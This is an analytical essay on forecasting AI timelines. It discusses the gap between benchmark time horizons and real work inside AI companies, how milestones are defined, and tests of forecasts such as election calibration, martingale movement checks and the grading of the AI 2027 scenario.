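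Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that a rise of one benchmark point or one doubling is always the same improvement in AI. Progress in the ability that matters may therefore be speeding up or slowing down even when benchmark results rise in a straight line.

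### The gap between benchmarks and company work

Naam tried to measure the gap using data on work inside OpenAI and Google. His 133-fold gap for September compared OpenAI's internal time horizon with an extrapolation for the most capable models in the industry. When he matched the extrapolations to the models the companies had measured, the gaps at an 80% success rate were 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

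ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in METR's human times of a factor of 2.3. That is too small to explain the gap, since it would still leave a 14-fold gap for OpenAI. Naam points to the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that the ECI, which he used for the extrapolation, might not be the ideal measure. His 26.7-hour figure for September is beyond the 16 hours that METR considered reliable in May, so it may be too high. If so, the gap would be smaller, but forecasts that depend on the same extrapolation would be no more reliable.

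Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain why the gap was 133-fold against the industry's best models but only 33-fold against matched ones. It cannot explain the 33-fold gap itself, because that comparison involves only OpenAI's models. Naam says Anthropic has not published comparable data about its own work.

The third objection is that employees sometimes give an AI tasks that nobody could finish as described. Even a few of these greatly reduce time horizons at high success rates. In an extreme case from METR's January note, if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero. In a milder case, GPT-5 has horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If 11% of tasks of every length were impossible, then by METR's curve the 50% horizon would fall to about 1 hour 40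 minutes, but the 80% horizon would fall to about 9 minutes.

OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of about two hours, 11 times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the ratio was 5.5. If impossible tasks made up 11% of the total and accounted for the whole difference between the two ratios, removing them would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. The calculation is rough, and the ratios may instead differ because research tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty than benchmark tasks do.

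Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap much lower. It reports that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap did not seem to be growing quickly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's, where the author had expected a factor of 4. The piece predates Naam's and does not refute his newer data, but it shows that a benchmark can understate what AI can do on some kinds of work and overstate it on others.

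### How much the gap matters for the date

A constant gap has a limited effect on the date, because horizons grow exponentially. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. A forecaster could over- or underestimate the size of a constant gap, so widening the forecast is a reasonable way to account for it.

A growing gap, which Naam's data suggest, has a much larger effect. Suppose the milestone is an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours. At METR's pace, reaching it takes 22 months from the extrapolated 26.7 hours and four years from 12 minutes. At half that pace, it takes eight years from 12 minutes. A forecaster who thinks the gap is growing has to change the growth rate, and a few months of company data are a weak basis for choosing a new one.

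The later dates also do not apply to every model. When Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required for an Automated Coder to one year, he was guessing what AI that scored that well on METR's tasks could do in practice. A forecaster who already expected benchmark hours to overstate real ability would count the gap twice by correcting for it again. The coding uplift method does not require converting benchmark hours into real ability, because it starts from how much AI helps programmers in their work.

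AI companies could also reorganise research to suit AI. If they make more of it automatically checkable, the 20-fold advantage on easily checked work becomes more relevant than the 33-fold gap on delegated tasks. But the choice of a research direction may be hard to check this way, and mistakes there often take months to show. Omitting the link between benchmarks and research therefore gives more reason to expect later dates than earlier ones, though the size of the delay depends on how much of their research AI companies can make checkable.

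### What counts as arrival

Transformative AI is even further removed from benchmarks than automated research is. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and forecasts for these can differ by decades. In one survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Even when the definition stayed the same, framing the question differently moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

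AI companies' own milestones can be just as unclear. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define that term more precisely to make the prediction testable. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company reported the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The two statements are compatible because the definition does not require any particular success rate, but a reader who saw only the first would probably imagine a more reliable system.

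The Automated Coder is more precisely defined, but its definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face, so observers will have to infer what the leading developer would choose. Very long time horizons are also hard to interpret. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who does the whole job independently. Its tasks involve no interaction with people, so METR cannot use them to answer the question.

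Redefining a milestone can move its date in either direction. Publishing a separate date for each definition is clearer than widening one distribution to cover several, which would not be a forecast of any one of them. Lifland and colleagues give separate dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher and for AI that can automate all white-collar work. Clearer definitions would not end disagreement among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

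### Obstacles and shortcuts that nobody has listed

Forecasters cannot list the factors they don't know their models omit, but they can still allow for them. They usually do so by choosing later dates, as Halstead and Lifland did in August.

The argument for later dates is that complicated projects usually meet obstacles their planners did not foresee. In the example with a data requirement, adding an obstacle raised the median wait from 5 years to 6.1. But a model can also omit a shortcut. With a second, independent route to the milestone, just as long and as uncertain as the first, AI would arrive by whichever was quicker, and the median would fall to 3.9 years. The case for a later date therefore depends on whether the model is more likely to have missed obstacles or shortcuts.

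A model that lists the steps to a milestone is more likely to omit obstacles than shortcuts, because its list may be missing a step. This argument is weaker for a model that extends a trend, because the measured growth rate already reflects the unexpected obstacles that developers met over the period the trend covers and the shortcuts they found, such as reasoning models. Only obstacles worse than past ones would slow that growth.

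The AI Futures Project's revisions do not favour one direction either. In December 2025 it moved its forecast later, largely because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Less than a year later, METR's findings pointed the other way. In August, Lifland still thought he had been right to expect a superhuman coder later than the AI 2027 model predicted. By November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced system, during 2027. If he is right, even that model's median of December 2028 was too late.

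A forecaster who has no reason to expect mainly obstacles or mainly shortcuts can widen the distribution by the same factor in both directions. Suppose the median wait is 2 years, with an 80% range from 1 year to 4. Halving the lower end and doubling the upper end gives a range from 6 months to 8 years. The median stays at 2 years, but if the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the longer late tail raises the average from 2.3 years to 3.6. The chance of arrival within 6 months also rises, from less than 1% to 10%.

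## Testing forecasts before the event arrives

Forecasters can widen a distribution by any factor, so they need a way to check whether it is wide enough. Weather forecasters can count how often it rained on the days they gave a 20% chance. If it rained on about 20% of those days, and their other probabilities also match how often it rained, their forecasts are calibrated. Nobody can do the same for an AI milestone, because it will arrive at most once. Forecasters of presidential elections have a milder version of this problem, because those elections recur but are rare.

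### A century of elections

Suppose a forecaster picks the winner in 75% of presidential elections, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four of them, and a pundit flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind. Otherwise they are tied. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it takes for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

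| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

Telling two good forecasters apart takes even longer. Suppose the favourite's true chance of winning is 89% in every election. A forecaster who always says 89% would need 28 years to be reasonably sure of having a better record than one who always says 50%, and 2,588 years to be as sure of beating one who always says 85%. These calculations assume that elections never change, so the real waits would be longer.

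In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), Gelman objects that this method counts only wins and losses. The elections of 1984 and 1996 were not close, and forecasters could predict the margins to within a few points, which a coin-flipper cannot do. Scoring the margins would reveal skill much sooner. Gelman does agree that election results cannot rank reasonable forecasts, such as those of The Economist and FiveThirtyEight, but he thinks the results can rule out very bad ones, such as those that gave Clinton a 99% chance in 2016.

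A single outcome can discredit a narrow forecast without confirming a wide one. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030. If it arrives in 2035, that will count against his forecast, but much less against Lifland's, whose 80% range ran to 2070. That comparison will come too late to help anyone who had to choose between the two forecasts before then.

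### What state results add

Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia. Elliott Morris, who then ran FiveThirtyEight's forecast, told Gelman that a random guesser would not even know that Wyoming votes Republican. These extra results help less than their number suggests, because a forecaster who is wrong about one state is often wrong about others. If any two states' results have a correlation of r, Grimmer and colleagues show that after T elections with N states each,

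variance of measured accuracy = σ² × (1 − r) ÷ (N × T) + σ² × r ÷ T

where σ² is the variance of a single result, scored 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. More states shrink only the first term. With r at 0.2, the 51 results from one election are worth about 4.6 independent ones, and even results from every county could not raise that above 5.

The researchers treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulated thousands of years of elections from it to find how long that model would take to reliably show a better record than its rivals. It needed more than 4,000 years to beat The Economist's model when judged by its errors in electoral votes, but 84 years when judged by the squared errors of its state probabilities. Using state results therefore greatly shortens the wait, though 84 years is still longer than most careers. A better record across the states also does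 not guarantee a better record at predicting the winner, which depends on a few large swing states.

Forecasters can test a timeline model against benchmark scores and company revenue, much as they can test an election model against state results. New scores and revenue figures arrive every few months, but they are correlated, as state results are, and none of them is the event being forecast.

### How far a forecast should move

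Another test looks at how a forecast changes over time and does not need the final outcome. If a forecaster says 60% today but expects to say 70% next month, 70% is already the better forecast. The possible rises and falls in a rational forecast should therefore cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) points out that a fall from 90% to 10% should then be very rare. At most one in nine candidates who reach 90% should later fall to 10%. Those who do should lose nine times out of ten, so if more than one in nine fell that far, more than 10% of the candidates who reached 90% would lose.

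Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test of how much a forecast moves in total. They square each change in the probability and add up the squares. For a forecast that starts at p and continues until the outcome is known,

expected sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

For example, the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0, a squared change of 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50%, also a squared change of 0.0625, and the second toss then moves the chance to 100% or 0, which adds 0.25. The squared changes add up to 0.0625 half the time and 0.3125 the other half, so their average total is 0.1875, or 0.25 × 0.75.

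A forecast that goes from 50% to 80%, then to 30%, then to 70% has squared changes of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16. These sum to 0.50, twice the total of 0.25 expected for a forecast that starts at 50%. At 70%, the forecaster should also expect another 0.21 by the time the outcome is known. A person whose forecast moves this much may be overreacting to each piece of news or forgetting earlier evidence.

But one such path proves little, because 0.25 is only an average and some rational forecasts move much more. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working version shows that a rational forecast starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of moving more than 2.69 in total. Their numerical work suggests that the true limit is about 1.31, still far above 0.50. Too little movement is even harder to detect. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he never makes one, a rational forecast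 rises from 50% to 100% in small daily steps, and the sum of their squares is close to zero.

The test is more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found 20% more movement than rational updating would produce. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to revise too much on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

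Even then, the test checks only how people revise their forecasts, so it can catch overreaction but can easily miss a structural error. Someone who begins with the wrong model and updates consistently within it can pass until the outcome arrives.

### The argument about 2016

In *Election Predictions as Martingales*, Taleb (2017) used the martingale property to criticise the 2016 election forecasts, citing revisions as large as a drop from 48% to 15%. He argued that when a lot can still change, a forecast should stay near 50% and barely move with the polls.

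Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, replied that Taleb had considered only one of two effects. If public opinion is volatile, a given lead is less likely to last, which moves the forecast towards 50%. But volatile opinion also produces larger leads, which move the forecast away from 50%, and the two effects cancel. If opinion drifts at random from an even start, a correct forecast halfway through the campaign is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, however volatile opinion is. On this view, FiveThirtyEight was not wrong to let Clinton's chance range from 55% to 85% over the last five months.

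Clayton is right about uncertainty that the campaign resolves. But a shared polling error stays hidden until election night, so forecasters who expect a large one should expect to learn less during the campaign. Between any two dates, a forecast's expected movement, measured as the sum of its squared changes, equals the expected fall in p × (1 − p). FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Clinton a 71% chance, which left p × (1 − p) at 0.21 before election night. If its final forecasts usually have about that much uncertainty, a forecast that starts at 50% should move only about 0.04 during the campaign. A single jump from 55% to 85% would add 0.09, although the same change in small steps would add less. Taleb's advice therefore suits forecasters whose main worry is that all the polls are wrong.

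If a timeline forecaster's main doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to research, a new score on those tasks should not move their forecast much.

### How the AI Futures medians moved

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecast revisions to try the movement test on dates. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in April 2026.

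| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his forecasts later largely because of changes to models. The first move followed corrections to the AI 2027 timeline model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The second followed early results from the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo's reasons had more to do with events. In August 2025 he largely agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's case for a later date, and in November he wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

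In 2026, the forecasts moved to earlier dates mainly because of new data. By April, METR had revised its tests and AI Futures Project had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both men then assumed a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo also changed one of the model's inputs by lowering the threshold for an Automated Coder, but he did so because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. The August forecasts were the first to use coding uplift and revenue, so part of the August shift reflects a change of method. The forecasts moved again in November, mainly because METR's report on Anthropic gave evidence of a speedup that was very unlikely under the August model. Kokotajlo had previously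 put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029, and Lifland and colleagues now all expected it during 2027.

When forecasting a date, the expected sum of squared changes in the forecast's mean equals the expected fall in its variance. If we treat the medians in the table as means, the squared changes add up to about 5 for Kokotajlo and 10.5 for Lifland, in years squared. If Lifland's distribution had a standard deviation of 10 years in April 2025, its variance was 100, and changes of this size would match a fall in the standard deviation to about 9.5 years. If the standard deviation was only 3 years, the variance was 9, so his forecast moved more in one year than he should have expected it to move before the milestone arrived.

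Lifland's forecasts have been closer to the first case. In August 2026 he gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, which implies a standard deviation of around ten years or more. His revisions are therefore compatible with rational updating, but his range is so wide that many other sets of revisions would be too.

A simulation can allow for new data by drawing different parameter values, but not for a bug in its own code or its replacement by a better model. Lifland moved his median by two years twice within seven months, largely for reasons like these. A forecaster with that record should expect further revisions of similar size and widen the simulation's range to allow for them.

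A long run of revisions in one direction can also be a sign that a forecaster is updating too slowly. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. He may have been slow to update because, by his account, he discounted early dates in 2021, thinking that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

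### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Forecasters can test their forecasts before the final milestone if they also predict intermediate events. AI 2027 contained many such predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast.

In February 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging over categories of predictions gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately, which they considered worse, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August they put the pace at 70–90%, but they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the rise does not measure acceleration alone.

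The scenario described the course of events the authors considered most likely, but their medians were later, so a pace below 100% does not mean that their probabilities were too optimistic. The figures also hide large differences between measures. In August, AI's contribution to research was far behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of that contribution at the scenario's start. Three months later, METR's report implied that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead. Revenue was ahead too. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

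### Other predictions that came due

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. If her January forecast was lognormal, she had given that outcome only about a 1% chance. METR may never be able to score either guess, because it lacks enough long tasks to measure such horizons reliably.

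The forecasters who answered AI Digest's survey did better. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions of where various measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
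| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. But the forecasters were hardly a typical group, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

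Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, which seriously limits the use of interim predictions for testing timelines. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about transformative AI, because they interpret the scores differently. A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones either. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, gave a median date of 2060 for an advanced AI system, while experts gave 2046. Hadshar found little evidence about which group to trust over such long periods.

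Superforecasters did worst on the questions that have since resolved. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public expected much too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

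Todd also scored his own August 2025 prediction that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

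Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### Many misses, one error

Because these misses are correlated, they are weaker evidence that forecasters are biased than the same number of independent misses would be. Suppose ten forecasts are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If their errors are independent, all ten will be too low only once in 1,024 times. If the errors follow a bell curve and any two have a correlation of 0.5, it will happen once in 11 times. For estimating the forecasters' average bias, ten errors with that correlation count as fewer than two independent ones.

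The misses have common causes, and a single misjudgment about the pace of progress can explain much of the record. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or whether progress would return to its earlier pace, so he often chose a number halfway between. Cotra's January forecast was a similar compromise. The faster trend continued, so forecasts of mathematics scores, coding scores and time horizons were all too low.

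Forecasters also relied on the same outdated data. The AI Digest survey gave all respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion for the companies' revenue, but the OpenAI figure was from August 2024. The correct baseline was about $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated data explains only a small part of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold, which hardly anyone expected.

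Forecasters can also agree because they relied on the same source. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several people besides the AI Futures Project who changed their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If METR overestimated the acceleration, it misled all of them. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed the findings, then decided that people were updating too quickly. If he is right, their forecasts should on average move back towards later dates, which the movement test could detect if enough people record their revisions.

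The case for a lasting bias is stronger when misses come from different periods. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, several years before the misses that Todd describes. But the errors have not all gone one way. From December 2022 until January 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027, and he then spent a year moving it later. The evidence suggests that most forecasters have tended to underestimate progress, but it comes from a few episodes rather than dozens of independent tests.

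### Why correcting for the last miss can fail

A forecaster who has been too slow several times may not improve the next forecast by moving it earlier. Correcting for the 2016 polling error, for example, would have made the 2018 polls worse. Switching methods after a miss is no safer. Grimmer and colleagues compared election forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the record of the party in power. Polls did better in 2008 and 2012, but a forecaster who then abandoned fundamentals would have dropped the method that did better in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, the two approaches had almost the same average error.

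AI forecasters have an advantage over pollsters because an underestimated growth rate keeps producing forecasts that are too low until the forecaster corrects it, whereas a polling error can reverse when the candidates and voters change. Todd says his forecasts improved after he adopted the faster trend at the end of 2025.

He corrected the cause of the error. Suppose a forecaster assumes that time horizons double every six months when they really double every four. The forecaster expects a fourfold increase over a year, but the actual increase is eightfold. Changing the doubling time to four months fixes the next forecast. If the forecaster also doubles that forecast because the last one was too low by half, the forecast becomes a 16-fold increase, which is twice the true figure.

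When several people contribute to one forecast, they can easily count the same evidence twice. A modeller may shorten the doubling time after a missed forecast, and a colleague who remembers the same miss may then move the final date earlier by hand. If forecasters record the reason for each revision, as the AI Futures Project has done for some of its changes, they can check whether a forecast already accounts for that evidence.
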